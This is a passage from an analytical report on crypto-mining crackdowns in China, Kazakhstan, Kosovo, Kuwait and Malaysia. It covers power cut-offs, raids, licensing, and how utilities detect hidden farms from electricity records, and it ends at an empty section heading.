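Sichuan's result is the most surprising, because hashrate plunged over the weekend of the cut-offs, which shows that many machines there did stop. George and colleagues suggest hidden hydropower and greater initial leniency in Sichuan as explanations. If official figures never included the power that some farms bought over private lines, closing those farms would not have reduced recorded consumption. Growth in other industries could also have hidden a fall, since the method removes a steady trend but not a sudden surge.

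At least some of the power that miners gave up probably went to other users, so China as a whole did not necessarily generate less electricity. Total generation in the mining provinces showed no clear change, and each sent an average of 1,679 GWh more a month to other provinces, a rise of 14%. Two large dams that opened in June 2021 supplied some of this increase, but Inner Mongolia also exported more without any new dam.

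### The blackout of April 2021

A month before the ban, hashrate had fallen quickly when Xinjiang lost power. On 10 April a coal mine in the region flooded, trapping 21 people. According to a person with knowledge of the investigation cited by Fortune, the mine had reopened without permission to help meet rising demand from cryptocurrency mining farms. After this and other coal-mine accidents, the authorities ordered safety inspections that cut off electricity across the region.

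The effect appeared within a day. On 16 April the network's estimated hashrate fell 24%, from 218 to 165 EH/s, according to a Taiwanese news report, ABMedia's *中國最大算力聚集地停電,比特幣全網算力大跌超 20%* (2021). Four large pools lost 18.9% to 33% of their hashrate in 24 hours (Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Mining Hash Rate Drops As Blackouts Instituted In China*). In Fortune (2021), de Vries, who studies Bitcoin's energy use, gave an estimate for the whole network that matches Barrett's 35%.

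The pools' own figures are probably the most reliable, because they do not depend on how quickly blocks arrive. The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate set to regain loss as Xinjiang miners gradually resume* uses these figures to put the average loss at about 20% on the following Wednesday and 13% soon after. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Hashrate Rebounds as Xinjiang Miners Come Back Online* (2021) reports that miners were back online by 27 April. The disruption lasted about eleven days.

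The network recovered quickly from April's drop because the machines had stayed on their racks and needed only electricity, whereas in June owners had to remove them. Observers could not tell the two cases apart from hashrate alone while it was still falling. In mid-June the estimate was 129.1 EH/s, close to April's low of about 125, and an analyst told CoinDesk (2021) that the decline was "consistent with other previous drops". The network then lost about another third of its hashrate.

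### One site and the whole country

The length of the shutdown depends on the start date used. Counting from the Sichuan notice of 18 June, the warehouse in Heishui shut down in about a day. All 26 listed sites had lost power by midnight on 20 June, according to Pandaily's *China's Bitcoin Miners Stumble amid Crypto Crackdown*, so the slowest took just over two days.

The nationwide fall in capacity took six weeks, from the State Council's statement on 21 May to the low in the seven-day average on 2 July. Sichuan issued its order four weeks into that period, and electricity companies then had until 25 June to find miners who were not on the list. A seven-day average also takes several days to reflect a change.

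Waiting for provinces to act, rather than disconnecting sites, therefore took up most of the six weeks. The April blackout removed about a fifth of the network in a day because one decision cut power to a whole region. If all the provinces had applied Sichuan's terms on 21 May, the farms they already knew about could have been offline within days, though finding hidden ones would still have taken longer.

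The delay also gave miners time to prepare. Between the May statement and the June cut-offs, Chinese owners took up the spare space at mining sites in Russia and Central Asia, according to The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate has recovered by 50% since June crash*.

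## Emergency cut-offs during power shortages: Kazakhstan and Kosovo

Kazakhstan and Kosovo acted against cryptocurrency miners in the winter of 2021–22 because both countries were short of electricity. In Kazakhstan, the state grid operator ordered power companies to stop supplying miners. The order worked quickly against registered farms but not against hidden ones. Kosovo banned mining altogether, but much of it took place in a region where the government had little control.

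### Rising demand and failing power stations

*Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021) reports that Kazakhstan's share of world hashrate rose from 8.8% in June 2021 to 18.1% in August, after miners began leaving China. Officials said the country's electricity use had grown by 8%. According to Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan energy officials shut down 13 illegal data farms In crypto crackdown*, this figure compares January to October 2021 with the same months of 2020. A government briefing note of 14 February 2022 puts electricity use for the whole of 2021 at 113.89 TWh, a rise of 6.1%. Use had grown by about 2% in each of the previous two years.

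Mining could explain most of the growth in electricity use beyond the usual 2%. That extra growth came to about 4.4 TWh, which a 1,000 MW load would use in six months. In October 2021 Kazakhstan's grid operator, KEGOC, put the mining load at over 1,000 MW, though some of those machines had been running before 2021.

However, the country was also short of working power stations. According to the briefing note, available capacity was 20.1 GW, but only about 15 GW was working on 11 February 2022, partly because outdated plants were under repair. This gap was about five times the mining load.

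The shortage was worst in the south. Most power stations are in the north, and the lines between the two regions can't carry enough electricity to meet southern demand, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023), which draws on three months of fieldwork. In the first ten months of 2021, consumption grew by 11.6% in the south and 5.7% in the north. A mining farm in the south therefore put more strain on the system than one of the same size beside a northern power station.

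### Rationing from autumn 2021

Rolling blackouts began in Kazakhstan in July 2021. By October the Energy Ministry and the grid operator, KEGOC, had changed the rules so that miners would lose power first if KEGOC had to reduce demand. From the end of that month, power companies had to replace any electricity that their plants failed to generate. Russia's state-controlled Inter RAO agreed to export power to Kazakhstan for the winter. The Kazakh government proposed a 100 MW limit for all new mines.

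Miners were soon losing power for long periods. In November the mining company Xive announced that it was closing its farm in the south. A local consultant told The Block that all the large centres had been off for about a month and were only then restarting (*Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*, 2022). The mining company BitFuFu was leaving for the United States, but the Chinese machine manufacturer Canaan was adding 10,000 machines in Kazakhstan.

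The government was meanwhile encouraging miners to register. By New Year its register listed 146 firms, of which 53 were mining and most of the others planned to start. From January 2022 miners had to pay an extra 1 tenge per kWh, about 0.23 US cents, or a twentieth of the typical price miners pay worldwide. Energy minister Magzum Mirzagaliyev promised that nobody was planning to cut off "white", or registered, miners. KEGOC cut them off less than three weeks after The Block reported his promise.

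### The internet shutdown of 5 January 2022

Before the cut-off, the government had accidentally revealed how much mining took place in the country. On 5 January, during violent protests over fuel prices and authoritarian rule, the largest telecoms provider shut down the internet, apparently on the president's orders. Miners need a connection to receive new blocks and submit their results, so the country's hashrate disappeared from the network.

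*Kazakhstan internet shutdown sheds light on a big Bitcoin mining mystery* (Tully, 2022) cites data from The Block's Larry Cermak showing that global hashrate fell 12% within a few hours of the shutdown. Three pools with customers in Kazakhstan, AntPool, Poolin and Binance Pool, each lost between 12% and 16% of their hashrate. The pools' own figures are more reliable here than an estimate from block times, which over four hours has a sampling error of about 20%, more than the drop itself.

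The drop was smaller than the 18% share that Cambridge had estimated for August, though the economist de Vries told Tully that the drop might approach 18% over a full day. Kazakhstan's share may also have shrunk after August, because large farms lost power in the autumn and some miners left. Any farm with a working satellite link would have stayed online during the shutdown. Kazakhstan therefore probably held at least 12% of world hashrate in early January, but it's unclear from the shutdown whether the August estimate was right.

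The internet shutdown hit registered and hidden farms alike, because neither can earn anything without a connection. The power cut-off later that month could not reach both. However, shutting down the internet meant taking most of the country offline, so it is an impractical way to enforce a mining ban.

### The memo of 21 January

In a memo on Friday 21 January 2022, KEGOC told 196 electricity generation, transmission and trading companies that the planned supply to "persons engaged in digital mining" was "completely canceled" from Monday 24 January until midnight on 31 January (Gkritsi, *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January*, 2022). A KEGOC spokeswoman confirmed the dates to Bloomberg (Bloomberg Law, *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region*, 2022). All 69 registered mining companies received notice, according to allcom.se's *Kazakhstan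 Shuts Down Crypto Mining Farms Till February*, which relays a local news site.

KEGOC could act over a weekend because it did not have to visit any mining farms. It runs the high-voltage grid and has no ordinary customers of its own, so it told the companies that supplied miners to stop selling them electricity. Those companies already knew which of their customers had declared themselves as miners.

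The industry association's president, Alan Dorjiyev, claimed that KEGOC had stopped supplying miners earlier, on 17 January. His group put the miners' losses at around $1 million a day, according to Neftegaz.RU. KEGOC later extended the restrictions to 7 February (ForkLog's *Power outages for miners in Kazakhstan extended for another week*).

It's unclear how much load the cut-off removed. A February statement from the Government of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*, mentions "380 MW electric power limits" for miners. This could mean that miners were allowed only 380 MW or that KEGOC had cut 380 MW. The second reading is more likely, because the same statement uses "limited" for capacity that inspectors had shut down. If so, either some registered miners kept their power or many had already stopped, because they had been using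 over 600 MW, according to Mirzagaliyev.

The cut-off did not prevent a major blackout the next day, 25 January. A short circuit in Uzbekistan shut down more than 1,500 MW of generation at a power station there. Uzbekistan then drew extra power through Kazakhstan's north–south lines, which overloaded and disconnected. About 1,800 MW of demand in southern Kazakhstan lost supply, according to KEGOC's *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022). KEGOC did not blame miners. In an inquiry to the government on 26 January, members of parliament blamed the systematic overloading of the north–south lines as demand grew. Hidden farms could have added to that load, but registered farms should already have been off.

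### Why hidden farms kept running

Registration gave the authorities an address and an electricity contract to act on. One owner of small mining farms in the south told Estecahandy she had declared them in 2021 to pay the correct electricity charges. Soon afterwards, staff from the power company arrived with police and told her to stop mining. A policeman laughed and told her they had found her because she had registered. Undeclared farms she knew of kept running.

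Unregistered miners often used electricity supplied to another customer. In November 2021, Energy Ministry inspectors found mining containers near one of KEGOC's large substations. The containers stood on the premises of a transformer maintenance company and belonged to another firm, which took its power through that company. The maintenance company had been entitled to 0.3 MW since 2007 (KEGOC), enough to run only 100 machines at 3 kW each. Because the supplier had it on record as a maintenance company, the supplier would not have identified it when ordered to disconnect miners.

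KEGOC wanted to disconnect hidden mining farms but had no legal right to inspect businesses for them. Regional companies supplied most customers, and other state bodies had the power to investigate. Finding a farm therefore required several organisations to share records and send people to the site.

Staff at some of those organisations were helping the miners, and memos to suppliers do little against farms that the suppliers' own staff are protecting. A farm in a former textile factory near Taraz, in the south, paid a preferential electricity rate meant for making clothes. Its owners had allegedly spent up to 1.5 million tenge, about $3,000, bribing employees of the regional grid and the local supplier. One miner told Estecahandy that the tycoon Alexander Klebanov's electricity companies had instructed workers to connect buildings without telling them that these were mining farms. In Ekibastuz,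 inspectors found a farm in the grounds of a coal-fired power station.

Officials did not know how much electricity hidden farms were using. In November 2021 the government thought it might be twice what registered farms used. Around New Year, Mirzagaliyev put it at 340 MW, just over half of what registered farms used. On 3 February 2022 the digital development minister, Bagdat Musin, put it at more than 1 GW, though hidden mining is unlikely to have tripled in a month.

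### The raids of February and March 2022

Kazakhstan's government sent mobile teams from the Energy Ministry and the police to look for hidden mining farms. It also planned to list organisations and check their past electricity use, according to the government's *Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Aerospace Industry developed comprehensive measures*.

In February the teams shut down 202 MW of mining capacity, enough to run about 67,000 machines of 3 kW each. The Energy Ministry counted 13 farms over about five days, while the Government of Kazakhstan counted 34 "objects" in four regions between 18 and 20 February. Both reported the same capacity, which suggests that they were describing the same operation. The counts may differ because some farms occupied several buildings. The average capacity was about 16 MW per farm by the ministry's count and 6 MW per object by the government's.

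On 15 March the Financial Monitoring Agency, which investigates economic crime, reported that 106 mining farms had closed. Of these, 55 had stopped voluntarily and the authorities had forced 51 to shut, suspecting them of evading tax and customs duties and of placing machines in special economic zones without permission (CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* (2022)). The agency opened 25 criminal cases and confiscated equipment worth about 100 billion tenge ($194 million), according to The Block's *Kazakhstan has confiscated nearly $200 million in mining equipment from unregistered miners* (2022).

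The agency named several well-connected people as owners or participants:

- Bolat Nazarbayev, brother of former president Nursultan Nazarbayev, and Klebanov, in the Pavlodar region.
- Kairat Sharipbayev, a former chairman of the state gas company and the husband of the former president's daughter Dariga, in the Aktobe region.
- Yerlan Nigmatulin, a businessman, in the Karaganda region.

All four had reportedly closed their farms voluntarily, and they were not charged with illegal mining. bne IntelliNews' *Kazakh authorities criticise ex-president Nazarbayev's brother over involvement in cryptomining* reports that the agency nevertheless published their names under a heading about illegal mining, two days after the arrest of one of the former president's nephews. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was reducing the Nazarbayev family's influence after the January unrest. Estecahandy argues that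 the campaign also served this aim by cutting off income to the former president's circle. The political conflict may have made it easier for inspectors to reach farms whose owners had once been too powerful to challenge.

The agency's estimate of the electricity saved looks too low, and it is not a reliable measure of what the raids achieved. The agency put the fall in national consumption at 600 MWh a day, an average load of 25 MW. The February raids alone shut down 202 MW of mining, which would use 4,848 MWh a day if it ran continuously. The agency may have meant 600 MW, or it may have counted only some of the farms.

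Some farms had armed protection or connections to organised crime. In the summer of 2022 police broke up a gang that had forced computer engineers to run a farm near Almaty. Authorities arrested 23 people, according to OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Arrests 23 for Running Crypto Crime Ring*.

### Licences and limits on where miners buy power

Tokayev wanted to keep the industry if it registered and paid tax. In February 2023 he signed a law on digital assets, effective that April, that replaced simple registration with licensing. Miners needed licences covering both the site and the machines. A farm had to be in a dedicated building in an industrial zone, or at least away from homes, because residential lines could easily overload. Miners also had to send at least 55% of the cryptocurrency they earned through services in the Astana International Financial Centre, a special legal zone, which helped the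 state trace and tax it.

The law also restricted where miners could buy electricity. At first they had to import it, which in practice meant buying from Russia, according to Estecahandy. This protected domestic supply but exposed miners to sanctions and to any Russian decision to stop exports. By 2026 the general rule was that miners bought power under ordinary market conditions.

Since 28 July 2026 the largest miners have had another option. Under the "strategic mining" rules described by Nakispekova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves*, they can sign long-term contracts with power stations at regulated prices if they give part of the cryptocurrency they mine to a state reserve. The main conditions are:

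- A miner must own a data centre of at least 150 MW at a single address.
- Each machine must compute at least 150 TH/s.
- All participants share a quota of 300 MW from one power station, Ekibastuz GRES-1.
- KEGOC and the Energy Ministry sit on the commission that oversees the scheme.

If each participant ran a 150 MW centre at full power, the quota would cover only two participants. The state could easily disconnect such sites because it would know where they were and which power station supplied them. But it would lose part of its own income by disconnecting them, which gives it a reason not to.

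In September 2026, Kazakhstan's government was also allowing miners to generate their own electricity from surplus gas at oil fields, partly to bring miners back to the country (Euronews' *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power generated by excess oil field* (2026)). These farms put less strain on the grid, but KEGOC can't switch off those with no grid connection. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov said the priority should now be control over energy use and transparent taxation instead of more mining capacity, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan explores new energy sources for cryptocurrency mining*.

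Licensing did not end hidden mining. Tengrinews' *Mining farm was uncovered in Astana* reports that investigators found a farm of nearly 1,300 machines that had operated from 2022 to 2024 disguised as an engine processing centre. The farm therefore started around the time of the first raids and kept running after licensing began. At 3 kW each, its machines would have drawn nearly 4 MW.

In a smaller case, the Financial Monitoring Agency reported in March 2026 that a man who had set up an unlicensed farm in August 2021, with 156 machines from Russia, had been sentenced to a year in prison. The court confiscated his machines and ordered him to pay the state 185 million tenge, the full value of what he had mined (Zakon.kz's *Казахстанец заработал 185 млн тенге на майнерах из России и лишился свободы* (2026)). But licensed miners were still competing with unlicensed ones in August 2026, according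 to Pitolin's *От гаражей к дата-центрам* (2026).

### Kosovo's emergency ban

Kosovo, a country of about 1.8 million people, had a smaller mining industry but also faced a severe power shortage. One of its two coal-fired power plants shut down in December 2021, and Kosovo had to import more than 40% of its energy while European prices were soaring. The government began power cuts on 22 December and on 24 December imposed emergency measures that could last up to 60 days.

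Sources give three dates for Kosovo's mining ban. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery* (2022) dates the government's decision to 29 December. *Kosovo Moves to Ban Crypto Mining in Face of Energy Crisis* (2022) links the ban to advice that a technical committee gave on 31 December. Economy Minister Artane Rizvanolli announced it on 4 January, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kosovo bans cryptocurrency mining to tackle power shortages*. These may be separate steps, though it would be odd for the committee to give its advice after the decision.

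The government did not have a list of farms to disconnect. Rizvanolli said that law enforcement would stop mining with help from other institutions, which would "identify the locations" (NDTV). Police began raids within days:

- On 6 January they seized machines in South Mitrovica.
- On 8 January they helped customs officers seize 272 Bitcoin machines in Leposavic, in the north, and arrested one person. They seized another 39 in the Pristina area the same day.
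- On 9 January they stopped a vehicle near Drenas carrying 116 graphics cards and other equipment.

Police had seized nearly 430 mining devices by 12 January, according to RFE/RL's *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times*.

Finance Minister Hekuran Murati estimated that the Leposavic machines used about 300,000 kWh a month, as much as 500 homes, and that this electricity cost €60,000 to €120,000 at import prices. At that rate, each machine drew about 1.5 kW on average, which is plausible for older models, and the largest of the early raids removed only about 0.4 MW of demand. If all 430 devices had been modern 3 kW machines, they would have drawn 1.3 MW.

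### Free electricity in the north

Much of Kosovo's mining took place in four mostly Serb municipalities in the north: North Mitrovica, Zubin Potok, Zvecan and Leposavic. Many residents reject Kosovo's 2008 declaration of independence from Serbia, and consumers there had not paid for electricity since the war in 1999. The government put the unpaid bill at around €12 million a year.

This made mining profitable even with inefficient machines. A miner in North Mitrovica told RFE/RL that he earned up to €2,000 a month from machines on his apartment balcony, about five times the average income. People also rented out attics, basements, garages and whole houses to miners. These farms were too small to stand out as a warehouse would, and their owners had no electricity bills to discourage them from using power.

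Kosovo's government had limited authority in the north, so it could not rely on the usual penalty of disconnecting customers who did not pay. It could in principle have cut supply to whole districts, but this would have left ordinary households without power in winter and worsened a political dispute that the European Union was trying to mediate. Police raids avoided these harms but required officers to find each site and enter contested territory. The seizure in Leposavic shows they could do this at least sometimes.

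The threat of a raid also led some miners whom police had not found to stop. The miner with machines on his balcony valued them at €20,000 to €30,000 and said he was stopping because of the ban. Others may have sold or moved their machines. The day after the announcement, sellers were still advertising new mining equipment online, and one offer was for 100 machines.

### Doubts about the ban's legality

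Kosovo had no law on cryptocurrency mining. The government had drafted one in October 2021, but parliament had not passed it. Legal expert Arber Jashari argued that this left "not enough of a legal basis" for a ban. Prishtina Insight distinguishes the government's emergency power to restrict electricity, which had a legal basis, from a ban on a particular activity, which apparently did not. A limit on how much power any customer could use might have been easier to defend, although it would still have been hard to enforce in the north.

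The co-owner of a cryptocurrency exchange in Pristina warned that confiscating legally purchased equipment could lead to court cases. Some owners had imported their machines openly and paid about 29.5% in customs duty and value-added tax, and others had borrowed money to buy them. TRT World's *Kosovo just banned crypto mining. Why?* (2022) reports that other critics thought the government should act against unpaid electricity instead of mining. Unpaid electricity was the reason for the boom in the north, but successive governments had been unable to collect payment there for 22 years.

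The emergency measures that Rizvanolli cited would have expired by 22 February 2022 unless the government renewed them. The government does not appear to have published a formal end date for the mining ban or a measurement of how much electricity the ban saved. Murati's figure is an estimate of how much electricity one group of machines could use, not a recorded fall in demand. A saving of one or two megawatts would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in a national grid's load.

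### Large farms, small farms and missing records

The size of the farms explains much of the difference between the two countries' results. Kazakhstan's teams removed 202 MW in a few days because the farms they found averaged at least 6 MW. The Leposavic raid removed 0.4 MW, so Kosovo's police would have needed nearly 500 raids of that size to remove as much.

Kazakhstan also had a large registered industry that KEGOC could stop through its suppliers, but the cut-off weakened the registration system that made this possible. Registered miners paid the extra charge and lost their power first, while many hidden miners avoided both. An owner deciding in February 2022 whether to register would have had good reason to stay hidden. To overcome that incentive, the later licensing rules needed to offer miners a reliable supply or make hiding much riskier. The strategic mining contracts offer a reliable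 supply only to a few very large sites.

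## How hidden farms are found from their use of electricity

Inspectors in Kazakhstan and Kosovo had to look for unregistered farms. Electricity companies can use their records to narrow such a search, because mining machines draw a lot of power day and night. What the records show depends on whether the miner steals the power, pays for it or gets it from outside the grid.

### The gap between supply and bills

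To find stolen power, a utility can compare the energy it sends into an area with the energy it bills there. Part of the difference is technical loss, the energy that wires and transformers turn into heat. The rest is non-technical loss, which is mostly theft but also includes faulty meters and billing errors. *Minimizing Electricity Theft using Smart Meters in AMI* (2012) gives the balance as:

non-technical loss = energy supplied − energy billed − technical loss

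Suppose a transformer serves 100 homes that each use 400 kWh a month, and the wires lose an amount equal to 5% of what customers use. A miner rents a building on the same transformer and runs 50 machines that each draw 3.3 kW, using power that bypasses the meter. Together the machines draw 165 kW, or 118,800 kWh over a 30-day month.

| Energy in a month (kWh) | Without the farm | With the farm |
|---|---|---|
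| Supplied through the transformer | 42,000 | 166,740 |
| Billed to the 100 homes | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Lost in the wires | 2,000 | 7,940 |
| Non-technical loss | 0 | 118,800 |

The farm leaves about 71% of the transformer's energy unbilled. Real wire losses rise faster than the load, so the flat 5% estimate is too simple, but no reasonable error in it could explain a gap this large. The size of the farm is realistic. On 29 April 2025, police in the Malaysian state of Terengganu seized 45 machines that had cost the utility RM36,000 a month, according to The Vibes' *Bitcoin mining operation busted in Terengganu over illegal power theft* (2025). At that rate, the example's 50 machines would cost RM40,000 a month, or about 8 US cents per kWh, a believable electricity price.

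The gap is much harder to notice when the meter is further from the farm. If the utility meters only the start of a feeder, a line that supplies many transformers, the same farm might share that line with 5,000 homes. The wires would then lose about 106,000 kWh a month, nearly as much as the farm takes, and the utility could blame the extra loss on old cables or bad meters. Metering every transformer avoids this problem, but the utility has to buy and install all the meters.

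Even a transformer meter narrows the search only to a group of customers. In *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for the thief by checking whose recorded consumption rises and falls with the area's non-technical loss. This can expose a customer whose meter under-records but whose daily pattern looks normal. It would probably work less well on a mining farm that bypasses its meter entirely, because the farm steals power at a nearly constant rate, which leaves little variation to match with customers' records. The date the loss first appeared may be more useful, since the utility can compare it with the dates new tenants moved in.

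### A load that stays flat

Engineers measure how steady a customer's demand is with the load factor:

load factor = average load / peak load

A home that uses 400 kWh a month has an average load of 0.56 kW. If its load peaks at 4 kW when the residents cook and run the air conditioning, its load factor (average load divided by peak load) is 0.14. A farm's load factor is close to 1, because its owner loses income whenever a machine is off.

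A farm that bypasses its meter still changes the load on the transformer. If the 100 homes together average 56 kW and peak at 150 kW, the transformer's load factor is 0.37. Adding the 165 kW farm raises the average to 221 kW, the peak to 315 kW, and the load factor to 0.70. The change is clearest before dawn, when the homes use very little.

Utilities can also compare a customer's total consumption with that of similar customers. A miner can spread machines over several buildings to avoid attention, but a single 3.3 kW machine uses about 2,400 kWh a month, six times as much as the home in the example. Switching the machines off for half of each day would lower the load factor to 0.5 but would also halve the miner's income.

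These comparisons work best in residential areas. *Efficient Power Theft Detection for Residential Consumers Using Mean Shift Data Mining* (2019) leaves out commercial customers because their needs vary so much. A cold store or a telephone exchange may also run at a high, steady load all year. Miners in Malaysia usually chose new commercial or industrial areas, or places with few passers-by, according to an official of the national utility quoted in The Vibes' *5278 crypto related electricity theft cases detected from 2018*.

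### Stolen, paid-for and off-grid power

The energy balance and the load pattern reveal different farms:

| Source of power | Gap between supply and bills | Pattern on the customer's meter |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen, bypassing the meter | Yes | Little or none |
| Bought from the utility | No | High and flat |
| Generated off the grid | No | None |

A miner who pays in full creates no gap between the power supplied and the power billed, however many machines are running. The utility may not want to look for such a miner, because it is being paid. A miner who steals power may have a meter that records only enough use for a few lights. Some miners buy part of their power and steal the rest, which reduces both their metered use and the gap. Off-grid farms, such as those on private lines from small dams in Sichuan, do not appear in the utility's records, so inspectors have to find them by other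 means.

### Heat, noise and complaints

Almost all the electricity a mining machine uses turns into heat, which fans have to blow out of the building. In Malaysia, police fly drones over shops and abandoned houses to look for unusually warm buildings, and officers on the ground carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). Miners have responded with heat shields. These can spread or delay the heat, but a farm that produces 165 kW of heat still has to get it out of the building or the machines will overheat.

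The fans are also loud. Some Malaysian miners played recordings of nature sounds to cover the noise, and neighbours complained about strange bird sounds. In the northern state of Perlis, police raided seven premises on 31 December 2025 after the public reported disruptions to the electricity supply, and seized 259 machines (Bernama's *Police Bust Illegal Bitcoin Mining, Seize Equipment Worth Nearly RM1 Mln* (2026)). A large hidden load is likely to cause such disruptions. The farm in the example would quadruple the average load on a transformer that the utility had chosen for 100 homes.

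Tip-offs cost little and work for all three kinds of power supply, and Iran has paid rewards for them. But they probably lead to only a minority of the farms found in Malaysia. An article on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's website reports about 1,699 mining-related complaints to the utility from 2020 to 2024, and an average of 2,303 theft cases a year. Even if every complaint had led to a different farm, complaints would account for only about 15% of the cases.

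### Why most flagged customers may be innocent

A utility with millions of customers has to use software to choose whom to inspect. Researchers have tested many such programs on electricity theft, though seldom on mining farms. *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for IIoT Smart Metering Networks* (2025) lists a 2016 test that detected 94% of malicious consumption patterns in data from an Irish smart-meter trial. A utility can't predict from the detection rate alone how many of its inspections would find a thief, because that also depends on how often the software flags honest customers and how rare thieves are.

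Bayes's rule combines the three numbers. If a share *p* of customers host a farm, the software detects a share *d* of the farms, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then the probability that a flagged customer really hosts a farm is:

P(farm | flagged) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If one customer in 1,000 hosts a farm, there are 100 farms among 100,000 customers. If the software detects 94% of farms, as in the Irish test, it flags 94 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of other customers, it flags 999 of the 99,900 without farms. Only 94 of the 1,093 flagged customers, or 8.6%, would then host a farm, so inspectors who visited them all would make more than ten wasted visits for each farm they found.

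A high accuracy figure can mislead for the same reason. If only one customer in 1,000 hosts a farm, a program that never flags anyone is 99.9% accurate. The same table lists accuracy above 99.5% for two other tests.

*The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that wasted visits are expensive because technicians have to go to each site. The best way to reduce them is to combine signals. If a transformer meter has shown a large gap among 100 customers, and one of them is responsible, then *p* is 1% instead of 0.1%. With the same software, the probability that a flagged customer is the miner rises to 49%. This optimistically assumes that the software still detects 94% of farms when the miner's own meter shows almost nothing.

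The closest thing to a measured success rate for finding illegal mining comes from the Manjung district in the Malaysian state of Perak. In December 2021 police inspected 75 premises there and found illegal mining at 30 of them, or 40% (Free Malaysia Today's *Illegal bitcoin mining found at 30 premises in Manjung* (2021)). Police presumably had reasons to suspect all 75, yet 45 were not mining. One operation can't establish a general rate or show how many farms in the district the police missed.

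### Kuwait's sweep of Al-Wafrah

Hidden farms were easier to find in Kuwait, where electricity is so heavily subsidised that miners had little reason to steal it, so their consumption appeared on their own meters. In April 2025 the electricity ministry noticed an unusual rise in demand and sent inspectors to Al-Wafrah, a residential area in the far south. *100 Homes in Al-Wafra Caught Using Power for Crypto Mining* (Arab Times, 2025) reports that they identified about 100 homes with abnormally high use. Consumption in these homes hardly changed between day and night or between seasons, which is very unusual in a country where air conditioning dominates household demand. Some had used over 100,000 kWh in March, about 20 times as much as their neighbours. The telecoms regulator also helped to trace internet addresses linked to mining.

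Few households could reach that level by accident, so the false-alarm rate was probably low. The farms were also concentrated in one area, which raises *p* in Bayes's rule. Police then raided the homes, and local media reported that they detained nearly 30 people and seized 50 homes (AGBI's *Kuwait cuts off crypto mining to save power* (2025)).

The ministry said consumption in Al-Wafrah fell by 55% after the operation (The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025)). Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) reports readings from the area's main transformer stations, where the load fell by 58%, from 85 MW to 36 MW. The weather was getting hotter at the time, which should have pushed the load up.

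The drop is surprisingly large for 100 homes. A home that uses 100,000 kWh in March draws 134 kW on average, so 100 such homes would draw about 13 MW, only a quarter of the 49 MW drop. Some homes may have used far more than 100,000 kWh, miners the inspectors had not found may have switched off when the raids began, and the two readings may come from different times of day. Still, a fall this large in one district within days is much better evidence than a count of seized machines, because it measures electricity use directly.

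The sweep also suggests that outsiders had underestimated Kuwait's mining. The Cambridge researchers put its share of world Bitcoin mining at 0.05% in 2022, but a single district's load of 49 MW is about 0.2% of Neumueller's estimate for the whole network in 2025. Mining was not the only cause of Kuwait's power crisis, a source at the electricity ministry told Reuters. Population growth, rising temperatures and late maintenance at power plants also contributed.

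Kuwait had banned cryptocurrency trading but had no law specifically on mining. An interior ministry official argued that mining was illegal anyway because nobody may practise a trade without a licence, and Kuwait issued no licences for mining.

### Malaysia's campaign

Mining is legal in Malaysia if miners pay for their power and pay their taxes, so the authorities mainly look for electricity theft. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), detected 610 mining-related theft cases in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The deputy home minister, Shamsul Anuar Nasarah, told parliament that the authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids and arrested 629 people between 2022 and May 2026 (The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026)).

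At 3 kW each, the seized machines would draw 227 MW, only slightly more than the 202 MW that Kazakhstan's inspectors shut down in a few days in February 2022. Malaysia took more than four years to seize them because its farms are so small. An average raid found 25 machines, which together draw about as much power as the 100 homes in the earlier example at a moderately busy hour.

TNB has several ways of finding them, which the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, described to parliament in November 2025 (The Star's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* (2025)):

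- A pilot project puts meters on distribution transformers, so that TNB can detect gaps and abnormal patterns close to the customer.
- Smart meters in customers' premises report in real time and can reveal tampering.
- An internal database records the owners and tenants of suspected premises and helps inspectors decide where to go.
- Advertising campaigns ask the public for tip-offs.

In December 2025, TNB and police followed up on high electricity use in Balik Pulau, Penang, and found 30 machines on illegal connections (Malay Mail, *Mystery electricity spike in Balik Pulau leads police to hidden bitcoin mine*, 2025).

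Fadillah put the losses at RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion) from 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, an average of about RM330,000 per site. In DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025), Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, said the total was probably a lower bound because it left out undetected farms and damage to transformers and cables.

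But the $1.1 billion total is hard to reconcile with other figures. MEXC lists TNB's losses for each year from 2020 to 2023, which add up to only RM338 million. If both figures were right, miners would have stolen more than RM4.2 billion in the next 20 months. At Terengganu's rate of RM800 per machine per month, this would have taken about 265,000 machines running the whole time, three and a half times as many as authorities seized in over four years of raids. The figures probably measure different things, such as confirmed bills in one and estimated theft in the other, so the total is best read as an official estimate.

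### Why farms keep reappearing

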